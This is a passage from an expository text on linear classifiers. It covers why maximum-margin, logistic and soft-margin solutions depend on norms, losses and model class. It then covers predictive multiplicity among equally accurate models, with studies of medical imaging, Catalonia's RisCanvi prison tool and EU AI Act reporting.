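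Crisp and Burges (1999), in *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, describe the same hyperplane using the convex hulls of the classes. A class's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all its points, like a rubber band stretched around pins. The maximum-margin hyperplane lies halfway between the two hulls.

Only the examples at the edge of the margin, the support vectors, determine the solution. Removing any other example leaves the hyperplane unchanged. If we leave out one example at a time, refit, and test the new hyperplane on the example we left out, it can misclassify that example only if it was a support vector. Cortes and Vapnik give a corresponding bound: on average over training sets, the error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. If about 30 of 1,000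 examples are support vectors, the bound is about 3%.

The number of dimensions does not appear in this bound, which matters because Cortes and Vapnik fitted curved boundaries by mapping the inputs into a much larger feature space and separating them there with a hyperplane. The resulting classifier is a support vector machine (SVM). Polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 features may need a billion dimensions. Cortes and Vapnik warn that not all separators in such a space will generalise well, and report a real problem in which the ratio of support vectors to examples was as low as 0.03.

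### Units and norms

The maximum-margin hyperplane is unique only after we choose how to measure distance. In the earlier example, the training points are (2, 1), labelled +, and (−2, −1), labelled −. The solution has weights in the direction (2, 1), so the new input (1, −1.5) gets the label +.

If someone records the second feature in other units, all its values are multiplied by some c. The training points become (2, c) and (−2, −c), and the new solution has weights (2, c). In the original units, this boundary has weights (2, c²), so the new input scores 2 − 1.5c², and its label changes to − when c exceeds about 1.15. By choosing c, we can make any separator with two positive weights the maximum-margin one.

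Developers often divide each feature by its standard deviation before fitting. This makes the result independent of the units, but the result then depends on the choice of scaling, and a few extreme values can change the standard deviation a lot. The result also still depends on nonlinear changes of scale. If a botanist records the logarithm of petal length, the midpoint between 1.9 cm and 3.0 cm moves from 2.45 cm to about 2.39 cm, and a flower with a 2.42 cm petal is assigned to the other species.

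A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The Euclidean norm uses straight-line distance, while two other norms use the largest change in any one feature or the sum of the absolute changes in all features. The margin is one divided by the size of w, and the norm determines how that size is measured. For the same two training points, the three norms give three different boundaries.

| How distance is measured | What the rule minimises | Direction of w | Label of (1, −1.5) |
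|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Length of w | (2, 1) | + |
| Largest change in one feature | Sum of the absolute weights | (1, 0) | + |
| Sum of the changes | Largest absolute weight | (1, 1) | − |

Even the maximum-margin boundary may not be unique under some norms. Suppose the training points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and we measure distance by the largest change in any one feature. Then the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and every mixture (t, 1 − t) between them give a margin of 1. The uniqueness proof fails because the average of two different weight vectors of equal size need not be smaller when size means the sum of the absolute weights.

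### A vote over all separators

In *Bayes Point Machines*, Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell (2001) consider all the separators instead of looking for the one with the largest margin. Suppose every direction of w is equally probable before we see any data. After we see the training data, only the separators remain possible, and they are still equally probable. If the initial assumption is right, no method makes fewer errors on average than predicting the label that most separators give a new input.

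In the perceptron example, the separators fill a wedge of about 127 degrees. The input (2, −1) scores 2w₁ − w₂, which is positive over about 82 of those degrees, so 65% of the separators label it + and 35% label it −. The vote on (1, −1) is tied. The vote therefore also measures how much the training data leave a label undecided, which a single hyperplane does not do directly.

A vote over infinitely many separators takes a lot of computation, so Herbrich and colleagues look for one hyperplane, which they call the Bayes point, that nearly reproduces its results. They approximate it by the centre of mass of the separators whose weight vectors have length 1. In two dimensions these vectors form a wedge, and the one in the middle always gives the majority label. In higher dimensions the centre of mass may not, because a plane through the centre of mass of a lopsided region need not halve its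 volume.

The centre of mass is hard to compute. One of their methods simulates a billiard ball bouncing inside the set of separators and averages its path. Another, which takes less computation, runs the perceptron rule on the same examples in different random orders and averages the resulting weight vectors, which differ because the rule's result depends on the order.

If all training inputs have the same length, the SVM solution is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set of separators. The two centres, the SVM solution and the Bayes point, are close when this set is roughly round and far apart when it is long and thin. Herbrich and colleagues illustrate this with ten training points in three dimensions and 10,000 test points. In a case with a long, thin set, the Bayes point had an error rate of 8.0% and the SVM 15.1%. In a rounder case, both were at about 6%. They present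 these examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the Bayes point is better in general.

The Bayes point had a lower average error rate than the SVM on six of seven benchmark data sets, each split at random 100 times into training and test data. On a heart disease data set, for example, its error rate was 22.8%, compared with 25.4% for the SVM. The SVM was slightly better on the seventh, with 15.4% against 15.9%. The Bayes point's advantage shrank when both methods were allowed to misclassify some training examples. On 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the SVM had an error rate of 1.4% and the Bayes point 1.46%.

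The Bayes point also depends on the coordinates. Herbrich and colleagues note that rotations of the data leave both solutions unchanged, but general linear transformations do not. If one feature is stretched, directions that were equally probable no longer are. The vote includes every separator, but the weight of each group of separators depends on the units.

### Six points that overlap

When no hyperplane separates the classes, it seems natural to look for the hyperplane with the fewest errors. For example, a training set with a single feature might have − examples at −2, −1 and 0.5, and + examples at −0.5, 1 and 2. A linear discriminant is then a threshold, with + on one side and − on the other.

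No threshold classifies all six correctly. If we label everything above the threshold +, a threshold between −1 and −0.5 makes one error, at 0.5, and a threshold between 0.5 and 1 makes one error, at −0.5. A threshold between −0.5 and 0.5 makes both errors. All other thresholds make at least two, and labelling the lower side + always makes at least three. The minimum is therefore one error, and infinitely many thresholds in two separate intervals reach it. Thresholds in the first interval label a new input at 0 as +, while those in the second label it as −.

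Logistic regression has exactly one solution for these data, and we can find its threshold by symmetry. If we reverse the sign of every feature value and swap the two classes, we get the same six examples back. The solution must therefore stay the same, so its threshold must be 0. The fitted discriminant is about f(x) = 1.35x.

This unique solution makes two errors, twice the minimum. The logistic loss depends on how far each misclassified example is from the boundary as well as on the number of errors. With the threshold at 0, both errors are close to the boundary, and the total loss is 3.99. Moving the threshold to 0.75 leaves only one error, but that example is 1.25 units on the wrong side, and two correctly classified examples are close to the boundary. Even with the best w for this threshold, the total loss is 4.51.

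Whether the six examples are separable depends on the model class. If we add x² and x³ as features, a discriminant can be any cubic polynomial, including

f(x) = (x + 0.75) · x · (x − 0.75)

The cubic is negative below −0.75, positive from there to 0, negative from 0 to 0.75, and positive above 0.75, so it classifies all six points correctly. Cubics can produce 52 of the 64 possible labellings of six points by Cover's count, while thresholds can produce only 12.

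Adding two features removed all the training errors, but it also made infinitely many separators possible again. The middle root can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. An input at 0.2 gets the label − if that root is at 0, and + if it is at 0.3.

### Why most algorithms do not count errors

With one feature, we can find the threshold that makes the fewest errors by trying one in each gap between the examples. With 100 features, hyperplanes through the origin can label 1,000 examples in general position in about 10¹³⁹ different ways, which is too many to try. Cortes and Vapnik point out that finding the hyperplane with the fewest errors is NP-complete in general. No known algorithm solves such problems in a time that grows only as a power of their size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

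Minimizing the number of errors would not give a unique answer even on a much faster computer. Brossier and Lafitte (2026), in *Analytical study of the optimal combination of binary classifiers*, study weighted votes among a fixed list of classifiers, where the weights act like those of a linear discriminant. They observe that infinitely many weight vectors reach the smallest number of errors, because a small enough change in the weights usually leaves all the labels unchanged. The error count is also flat almost everywhere, so an algorithm can't use its slope to adjust the weights.

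Most algorithms therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex penalty that replaces the error count. Two such losses are the logistic loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero for examples that score at least 1 on the correct side and increases linearly for the rest. With a convex loss, an algorithm that keeps going downhill will approach the lowest value.

Brossier and Lafitte show that a convex loss can have one minimum, many, or none, so convexity alone does not guarantee a unique solution. When there is no minimum, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow but never reaches its limit. They warn that this case is hard to detect numerically, and that different standard optimisation packages may then return different "solutions".

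### When logistic regression has a solution

Suppose some w separates the training data. Every y(w·x) is then positive, so doubling w doubles these values and reduces every logistic loss. With repeated doubling, the total loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite w minimizes it. This happens with the cubic features in the six-point example.

The squared loss also penalises examples that score far above 1 on the correct side. Making the weights ever larger eventually increases this loss, and least squares has a solution for both separable and overlapping data.

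Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, worked out when logistic regression has a solution. The data must overlap, meaning that every hyperplane has at least one example strictly on the wrong side. This excludes the borderline case in which some hyperplane has no example on the wrong side but passes through some examples. Suppose the − examples are at −1 and 0 and the + examples are at 0 and 1. A threshold at 0 has no example strictly on the wrong side. As w grows, the loss of the two outer examples falls towards zero while the loss of the two at 0 stays the same, so again there is no best w.

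When the data overlap, making w longer in any direction pushes some example further onto the wrong side, and that example's loss grows without limit. The total loss therefore eventually rises in every direction, so it has a minimum at some finite w.

The minimum is unique if the inputs also span the whole space. The logistic loss curves upwards everywhere, so if two solutions gave any training example different scores, their midpoint would have a lower total loss. All solutions therefore give the training data the same scores, and these determine w if the inputs span the space. If the inputs don't span it, we can move w in a direction perpendicular to all of them without changing the loss, for example by changing only the covered pixel's weight in the camera example, so overlapping data can still have infinitely many solutions.

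The overlap that makes the solution possible may depend on very few examples. In *Measuring overlap in logistic regression*, Christmann and Rousseeuw (1999) searched for the smallest number of examples whose removal would destroy the overlap. For 189 births at a US hospital, described by ten features and classified by low birth weight, removing five was enough, but separating the rest without error would have required removing 47. For 150 households in a study of food stamps, the numbers were six and 17. A third data set, on carriers of haemophilia, was already separable. Their search is approximate with two or more features, so the true minimum may be lower.

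The way people record a feature can matter just as much. The software company Minitab gives an example in *What are complete separation and quasi complete separation*, using eight records of how long people had been employed and whether some event occurred. If length of employment is recorded in four categories, the event occurs in both records in the lowest category and in neither record in the highest, so the weights for these categories can grow without limit. If it is recorded in days instead, the event occurs at 241 days but not at 176 or 185, so the data overlap and a solution exists.

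### The soft margin

Cortes and Vapnik extended the maximum-margin rule to overlapping data by letting examples violate the margin at a price. In its most common form, the soft-margin SVM minimises

½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term gets smaller as the margin widens, and the second adds up the hinge losses. The developer chooses the positive number C, which sets how heavily violations are penalised. A solution exists for any training set with both classes, separable or not, because the first term stops the weights from growing without limit.

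Burges and Crisp (1999), in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution*, prove that w is always unique in this problem but b may not be. The six-point example shows both cases. If C is 1 or more, w = 1 and the threshold is at 0. If C is 2/3, w = 2/3, but the threshold can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. Moving it to the right within this range increases the losses of the + examples at −0.5 and 1 and reduces the losses of the − examples at −1 and 0.5 by the same amount, so the total loss doesn't change.

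Burges and Crisp give an even simpler example, with one + example at 1 and one − example at −1. If C is 1/4, every threshold between the two points gives the same objective value, although the original maximum-margin rule would put the threshold at 0. They conclude that such ties are the exception, because they occur only when the whole margin region can shift sideways without changing that value. They suggest two ways to choose b, each of which adds a criterion to the loss and the norm. One uses separate validation data. The other raises the hinge losses to a power slightly above 1, which makes the solution unique, and takes the limit of b as the power falls towards 1.

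### How overlapping classes become separable

Two classes can overlap even when a particular sample from them does not. For example, suppose a disease is present in 60% of patients with a certain scan result. No classifier that uses only the scan can be right about all such patients. But if we take few enough patients and describe each with enough numbers, some hyperplane will separate the sick from the healthy in our sample.

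Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated how many features make the training data separable. They assume that the n inputs follow a normal distribution in d dimensions and that logistic regression is the correct model, so the log-odds of the label are a linear function of the input. As n and d grow together, the probability that the training data are separable approaches 0 if d/n is below a critical value and 1 if it is above. The logistic solution exists if the data overlap, but not if they are separable.

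If both classes are equally common, the critical value is

min over t of E[max(0, tV − Z)²]

where E is the average over two independent random quantities. Z is a standard normal variable. V is the label times the true linear score of an input, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so it is mostly positive when the features predict the label well.

When the labels are pure noise, V is a standard normal variable, and tV − Z is symmetric around zero with a mean square of 1 + t². Positive values contribute half of this, so the formula gives (1 + t²)/2. This is smallest at t = 0, so the critical ratio is one half, which agrees with Cover's capacity of two examples per dimension.

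Real signal lowers the critical ratio because it helps a hyperplane separate the sample. If the true log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives a critical ratio of about 0.35, even though the Bayes classifier is wrong about 22% of the time. With 1,000 examples, a hyperplane can then usually separate the sample without error once there are more than about 350 features. If a developer keeps adding features, even uninformative ones, logistic regression will eventually go from having a unique solution to having none.

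Unequal classes lower the critical ratio too. If 90% of the labels are positive and the features carry no signal, the critical ratio is 0.255. Candès and Sur checked this with simulated data sets of 4,000 examples, where the critical number of features is about 1,020. In 50 repetitions at each setting, the solution always existed when d/n was below 0.24 and never existed when it was above 0.28. With pure-noise labels and equal classes, the solution existed in every repetition with d/n below 0.5.

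The calculation depends on normally distributed inputs, but *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends it to a wider family of elliptical distributions and to other two-class models. As with Cover's count, data that lie in fewer dimensions than there are features would be harder to separate than data that fill all the dimensions.

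Most software still returns an answer when a developer fits a logistic regression above the critical ratio, because the algorithm stops after a certain number of steps. The length of the weight vector w then depends on when the algorithm stopped, and its direction may too. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and if it runs for long enough, the direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin hyperplane. Adding a penalty on the length of w, like the first term of the soft-margin SVM, ensures that a logistic solution exists for any data, but the developer then has to choose the strength of the penalty.

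### Whether a good choice counts as knowledge

In each of these cases, the unique boundary depends on the loss, norm and model class as well as the training data. One could argue that choosing these well is a matter of knowledge and not arbitrary, and Fisher's discriminant supports this. If we know that its assumptions hold, the rule approaches the Bayes classifier as the sample grows, and other separators are worse.

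An engineer can also use knowledge of the inputs to choose a norm. The maximum-margin hyperplane allows the largest change to any training input before its label flips, measured in the chosen norm. For the training points (2, 1) and (−2, −1), suppose each feature comes from its own sensor, and each sensor can be off by up to the same amount. The norm should then be the largest change in any one feature, which gives weights (1, 0). If the limit applies to the sensors' total error instead, the norm should be the sum of the absolute changes, which gives weights (1, 1). The two boundaries classify the input (1, −1.5) differently, and the limits on sensor error give a reason to prefer one of them.

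Many choices have no such reason behind them. Developers often use the logistic loss because it is convex and gives probabilities, or Euclidean distance because it is the default. Convenience is a good reason to use a method, but it isn't evidence about where the boundary should be. In the six-point example, the convenient loss gave twice the minimum number of training errors. Brossier and Lafitte suggest that if switching to another reasonable loss changes a decision, we should treat this as a warning that the data are of poor quality for making that decision.

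A well-founded choice of boundary may still be wrong, and separable training data cannot reveal the mistake, because every separator classifies them perfectly. Test data from the same distribution can help if the classifiers' error rates differ enough. In the long, thin example of Herbrich and colleagues, the Bayes point clearly outperformed the SVM on 10,000 test points. On the handwritten digits, however, the error rates of 1.4% and 1.46% differ by about six images in 10,000, too few to prefer either rule. Nearly equal error rates also do not show that two classifiers agree on individual images. Later work on Rashomon sets, the collections of almost equally accurate models, examines this problem in detail.

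Ordinary test data may be no help at all for changed inputs. The maximum-margin w is a weighted sum of training inputs, so in the camera example it always gives the covered pixel a weight of 0. Unlike the perceptron rule's weight, this one does not depend on random starting weights, so two runs will agree when the new camera is installed. But the weight is 0 only because the rule selects for short weight vectors, and it would be 0 even if the pixel, once uncovered, turned out to be the best predictor of the class.

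## Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals, 2001–2026

Two classifiers with the same error rate may make their errors on different people. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) recount in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* that the statistician Leo Breiman had seen decision trees trained on slightly altered data, and small neural networks started from different weights, reach different solutions with about the same error rates. In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. When models with similar error rates give the same person different labels, researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

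### Measuring disagreement

A Rashomon set makes "about the same error rate" precise. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, use the standard definition. Let H be the model class, L(h) the error rate of a model h on a data set, and h* a model in H with the lowest error rate. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

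With ε = 0, the set contains only models tied for the lowest error rate, such as the thresholds that each made one error on the six overlapping points. With ε = 1% and a best error rate of 20%, it contains every model with an error rate of up to 21%. Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so researchers usually train many models and keep the accurate ones.

Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun introduced two measures of predictive multiplicity in 2020. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that can change when one competing model replaces the model in use. The following made-up example has ten people and three models.

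| Person | True label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | − | − |
| 2 | − | + | + | − |
| 3 | + | − | + | + |
| 4 | − | − | + | − |
| 5 | + | + | + | − |
| 6 | − | − | − | + |
| 7 to 10 | − | − | − | − |

Each model makes three errors, so all three have an error rate of 30%. They conflict on persons 2 to 6, so the ambiguity is 50%. If model A is in use, switching to B changes two labels and switching to C changes four, so the discrepancy is 40%. Two models picked at random disagree on 33% of people on average. All three models are wrong about person 1, but the three disagreement measures don't count this error because the models agree.

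Ambiguity can only grow as we add models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) measured it on COMPAS, a much-studied set of US records for predicting who will reoffend. They found an ambiguity of 48% with 500 decision trees and 52% with the complete Rashomon set of sparse trees, which contains more than two million models. Singh and Castillo list earlier work by Marx and his co-authors among the studies that found substantial multiplicity on COMPAS.

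The 52% figure includes every case where even one tree in two million gives a different label, so it does not show how evenly the models split. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose the conflict ratio, the share of models that give the minority label for a given case. It runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Their δ-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a threshold δ, which separates mild conflicts from serious ones.

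### Fifty versions of each medical classifier

Lockfisch and colleagues measured how much the random seed alone can matter in medical imaging. They used five data sets (abdominal CT, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays) and four network architectures. For each of the 20 combinations, they took a network already trained on everyday photographs, gave it a new last layer with random starting weights, and trained the whole network on the medical images. They did this 50 times per combination, changing only those starting weights. They trained another 500 networks to compare sizes, for a total of 1,500.

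Accuracy on the finite validation and test sets varied by as much as 16% within a group. The team computed a 95% confidence interval for each model's error rate and treated two models as indistinguishable if their intervals overlapped. By this criterion, all but two of the 1,000 main models were indistinguishable from the best in their group.

The criterion is lenient, however, as Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge. For one group of breast ultrasound models, the best network misclassified 15 of 156 test images, and another had to misclassify about 34 before it counted as worse. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it uses only the images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. By this test, only six of the other 49 ConvNeXt networks for abdominal CT were indistinguishable from the best on the test set.

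Some of that difference is luck, since the particular test images probably helped the top scorer among the 50. When the team instead compared the other 49 models with the first one they had trained, McNemar's test showed no significant difference for 33 of them. Every group also included some models that did not differ significantly from the best. This is good evidence that no single model stood out as the best, but weaker evidence that nearly all 50 were equally good.

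The share of test images on which at least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with ConvNeXt, to 50%, for breast ultrasound with an EfficientNet. Two models picked at random from the same 50 disagreed much less often, on about 0.4% and 10.6% of images respectively. The 50% figure also comes from the smallest data set, which had 546 training images and 156 test images. Still, for a patient whose scan was in the half on which the models disagreed, the diagnosis could depend on random numbers unrelated to the scan.

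Lockfisch and colleagues varied only one source of randomness. Apicella and colleagues compared three by training pools of 100 networks. Within each pool, they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the examples, or only dropout, which switches off random units during training. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-best models than varying the order or dropout, but those models disagreed more with one another. The number of near-best models is therefore a poor guide to how often they disagree.

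### Larger networks

A richer model class contains more boundaries that fit the same data, so larger networks might disagree more. Emily Black and co-authors argued in 2022 that multiplicity should rise when developers increase accuracy by making models more complex. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this with two EfficientNets that had 5.3 million and 19.5 million adjustable weights.

On retinal scans, the larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and full agreement rose by 12.8 points. On the other three data sets, neither accuracy nor full agreement changed by more than 0.7 points. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that a larger network reduces disagreement when it improves accuracy and otherwise has little effect. Two sizes of one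 architecture are weak evidence for a general rule. Both networks also had far more weights than training examples, so the comparison does not cover small models.

Results for individual patients can also change when the totals stay stable. The larger network was no more accurate on chest X-rays, but 5.2% of the images switched between full agreement and some disagreement among the models.

### Voting and abstaining

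The simplest remedy is to train several models and take a majority vote. Suppose 60% of all the models that training could produce would label a case +. Two models picked at random then disagree on it 48% of the time. A committee of 11 models labels it + about 75% of the time, so two such committees still disagree 37% of the time. With 101 models, the committee labels it + about 98% of the time. A large committee therefore gives a repeatable answer, but if 60% of the models are wrong about a case, the committee will be wrong almost every time.

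Lockfisch and colleagues tried a stricter committee, which answers only if all its members agree and otherwise leaves the case to a human expert. With ten members, such committees agreed with each other more often than single models did in 18 of the 20 combinations; the two exceptions were both breast ultrasound groups. For one group of retinal models, agreement rose from 94.0% to 96.2%. These figures understate the benefit because cases where one committee abstains are not counted as agreement.

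If a share p of the possible models labels a case +, a committee of ten that answers only when all its members agree will answer with probability p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰. Two such committees give opposite answers with probability 2p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is never more than about two in a million. But even when p is 0.9, a committee answers only 35% of the time, so the chance that one of two committees answers and the other abstains is 45%. The seeds therefore hardly change which label a patient gets from the machine, but they still affect whether the machine or a doctor decides.

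Requiring all the models in a committee to agree does not catch errors that they all make. On the chest X-rays, the committees kept many wrong answers that the models agreed on.

### A prison risk tool in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. It uses logistic regression to combine 43 features, such as age at first offence and level of education. Staff consider its risk levels when they prepare decisions on parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and used them to study possible replacements for RisCanvi.

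Their models add up whole-number points for each feature. No feature may have a negative weight, so a worse entry can never lower the risk score and progress in rehabilitation can never raise it. They took the best model from each of ten runs and searched for models whose error rate was within one percentage point of that model's and differed little between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This gave a pool of 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019.

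The weights varied widely across the 78 models, but two models chosen at random gave a random person the same label 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements involved people whose scores were close to the threshold.

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest agreement that the error rates allow. If r of K models misclassify a person, the other K − r are right, so r(K − r) pairs of models disagree. For a fixed total number of errors, the number of disagreeing pairs is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over people. With many models and an average error rate e, the share of disagreeing pairs can then reach about 2e(1 − e). The basic scoring models had an average test error of 35.4%. If the pool erred equally often, agreement could be as low as about 54%. The observed 91% is far higher because the models mostly make the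 same errors.

Much of the apparent contrast between this result and the one for medical images comes from the choice of measure. The 78 models disagree on about 30% of people by the measure that gave Lockfisch and colleagues their range of 1.2% to 50%. The models' pairwise disagreement of 9% is higher than in nearly all of the 20 medical combinations. Their disagreement is low only relative to their errors. Singh and Castillo point out that the extra conditions on weights and group differences may have narrowed the pool of models. They also leave open whether an acceptable model that their search missed would change a given person's label.

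For the contested cases, they propose a lowest-risk policy that gives each inmate the lowest score any model in the pool assigns. A person then counts as a likely reoffender only if all 78 models classify them as one. They justify this by the legal principle of deciding in favour of the defendant when in doubt.

| Test results for 2019 releases | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Accuracy |
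|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 5.2% | 84.3% | 71.5% |
| Basic scoring models, average | 43.0% | 17.0% | 64.6% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 27.8% | 31.1% | 71.2% |

Compared with the average basic model, the policy would have spared about 200 people a wrong flag and missed nearly 80 more reoffenders. The average of the accuracy on reoffenders and the accuracy on others hardly changed (70.0% and 70.6%), so the policy mainly trades one kind of error for the other. Part of its success may also come from skewed training data. For releases after 2014, Singh and Castillo could include only people who had already reoffended, which pushes the models towards overestimating risk. The policy also becomes more lenient as a developer trains more models, because adding a model to the pool can lower a person's score but never raise it.

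### When disagreement equals error

Yiding Jiang and co-authors described a regularity in neural networks called the generalization disagreement equality. If we train the same network twice with different seeds, the share of test inputs on which the two runs disagree is about equal to their error rate. Measuring disagreement needs no labels, so a developer could use the equality to estimate the error rate on new, unlabelled inputs.

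The disagreement rate between two random runs equals the error rate of one exactly when the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. Calibration means that among inputs for which a share q of runs predict a given class, that class is correct for a fraction q. Suppose 80% of runs predict + for each of 100 inputs, and 80 of these inputs really are +. A random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32. Under calibration, the second run's prediction is distributed like the true label, so the first run is as likely to disagree with it as to be wrong.

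Lockfisch and colleagues cite the equality and say that networks like theirs are naturally calibrated in this way. Their results for one architecture, EfficientNetB2, only partly support this.

| Data set | Average error rate | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Abdominal CT | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Breast ultrasound | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| Retinal scans | 11.9% | 4.7% |
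| Chest X-rays | at least 16.4% | 2.7% |

On breast ultrasound the disagreement and error rates nearly match. On chest X-rays the error rate is at least six times the disagreement rate, so using disagreement to estimate error would have made the models seem far more accurate than they were. The 50 runs differed only in the starting weights of one layer, which may have left them too similar for disagreement to reveal their errors. Noisy or systematically different labels could also produce this gap, since retraining on them would not reveal the problem. The RisCanvi pool shows a similar gap, with 9% disagreement and roughly 35% error, although its models are not independent runs of one training procedure.

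Even without calibration, the average error rate of any two models is at least half the rate at which they disagree, as in the earlier bound for two separators. Frequent disagreement therefore proves that the models make errors, but they can also be inaccurate when they usually agree.

### Arbitrariness, uncertainty or opportunity

Researchers disagree about whether predictive multiplicity wrongs anyone. Someone who is refused a loan could point to an equally accurate model that would have approved it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) reports that Black and her co-authors call this a "crisis of justifiability". The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, unless some other right requires a reason for it. Lockfisch and colleagues reply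 that patients arguably have such rights, because they are entitled to informed consent and consistent, evidence-based treatment.

Others could answer that the models' disagreement reflects only ordinary uncertainty. If half the people with a certain record reoffend, no rule that uses only the record can predict better than a coin toss which of them will. Choosing one model for everybody makes the label repeatable but no better supported. Spanish prison law, which Singh and Castillo cite, calls for a "probability judgment" about an inmate's future behaviour.

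This answer works only if disagreement tracks the uncertainty, and an experiment by Frohnapfel and colleagues shows that it may not. They generated two-dimensional points, half of them in a region where both labels were equally likely. 10,000 decision trees trained on the same 8,000 points largely agreed even in that region. When they trained only 200 trees, each on a different random resample of 800 points, the conflict ratios came close to the true value of 0.5. Models trained on the same data can all fit the same chance patterns in it, so their agreement about a person may be just as arbitrary as a conflict would be.

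Aaron Roth and co-authors argue that such conflicts need not be final. Suppose two models assess the same 1,000 people, and one gives each of them a 30% risk of reoffending while the other gives 70%. If 600 of them reoffend, the first model is off by 30 percentage points and the second by 10. Whatever the outcome, at least one model must be off by 20 points or more, and we can correct it. This method requires outcomes for a large enough group, so we can use it to find and correct some of the errors behind disagreements, but not to determine which model was right about one person.

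Haghighat and colleagues also see an advantage in having many good models, because a developer can choose one that is fairer, more robust or easier to understand while losing little accuracy. The RisCanvi results support this only modestly. On the training data, the largest gap between groups in the rate of wrong flags was 30.1 percentage points for the basic models and 14.2 under the lowest-risk policy. On the 2019 releases, the gap for the basic models was only 2.5 points, which left little room for improvement.

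### Making models agree

Haghighat and colleagues turn Roth's argument into a procedure called pairwise reconciliation. It takes a pool of 25 good models and finds the two whose predicted probabilities differ most on held-out data. It then collects the cases where one of the two predicts a clearly higher probability, and uses the outcomes to check which model did worse on them. It shifts that model's predictions towards the outcomes and the pool's original average, and keeps the change only if the model's error falls. The procedure repeats these steps until the models nearly agree or no further change helps.

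On the COMPAS data, reconciliation cut by 99.8% the share of predictions that differed by more than 0.05 between two models. Accuracy fell by 0.7% compared with averaging the models. On three other data sets, accuracy rose slightly and disagreement fell by 91% to 99.7%.

Much of this agreement comes from pulling the models towards each other. Haghighat and colleagues also measured the gap between predictions and the outcomes of similar people, which shrank by only 1% to 5%. They recognise that reconciliation cannot find an error that all the models share, and combine it with a second step that corrects each model against nearby cases. The consensus also depends on which models are in the pool, because each correction uses the pool's average. Two teams with different pools could each remove all disagreement within their pool and still give the same person different labels.

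Another of their steps flips any training label that strongly contradicts the average of the models, and can then retrain the models. This helps when the label is a recording error, but when the label is right, as for person 1 in the table of ten people, it removes the only evidence that every model is wrong.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, keep the disagreement between models and use it to decide which cases go to a human expert. They score each case by combining how clearly the ensemble favours one label with how much each model's output changes under small changes to the input. In their experiments, ensembles let far fewer errors through unreviewed than a single model did, but referred moderately more cases. They also warn that several models may agree and all be wrong.

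### Reporting conflict under the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues want providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose these conflicts. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls for documentation of a system's accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall. It does not specify how to measure accuracy for one person, so they suggest using the conflict ratio. A provider would train a few hundred alternative models, varying both the training data and the settings, and keep some that perform well. An employer or public authority using the system could then run each new case through all the models kept and send it to a human if their predictions conflict.

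This is a proposal for how to comply with the Act, and Frohnapfel and colleagues say that parts of it go beyond what the Act requires of users. The technical standards for assessing accuracy were unfinished when they wrote. A provider could also report much less conflict for the same system if it chose a narrow tolerance or trained all the alternatives on the same data. In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues kept every model within ten percentage points of the best, a tolerance ten times as wide as the one for the 78 RisCanvi models.

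A more basic problem is that the conflict ratio measures agreement, while the Act concerns accuracy. A high ratio is a good reason to distrust a label, but a ratio of 0 may mean that the case is easy, that the provider tried too few alternatives, or that every model makes the same mistake. On the chest X-rays, models agreed about 97% of the time and were wrong about 17% of the time, so the ratio would have given little or no warning of most errors.

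## Why the boundary passes close to most inputs, 2013–2026

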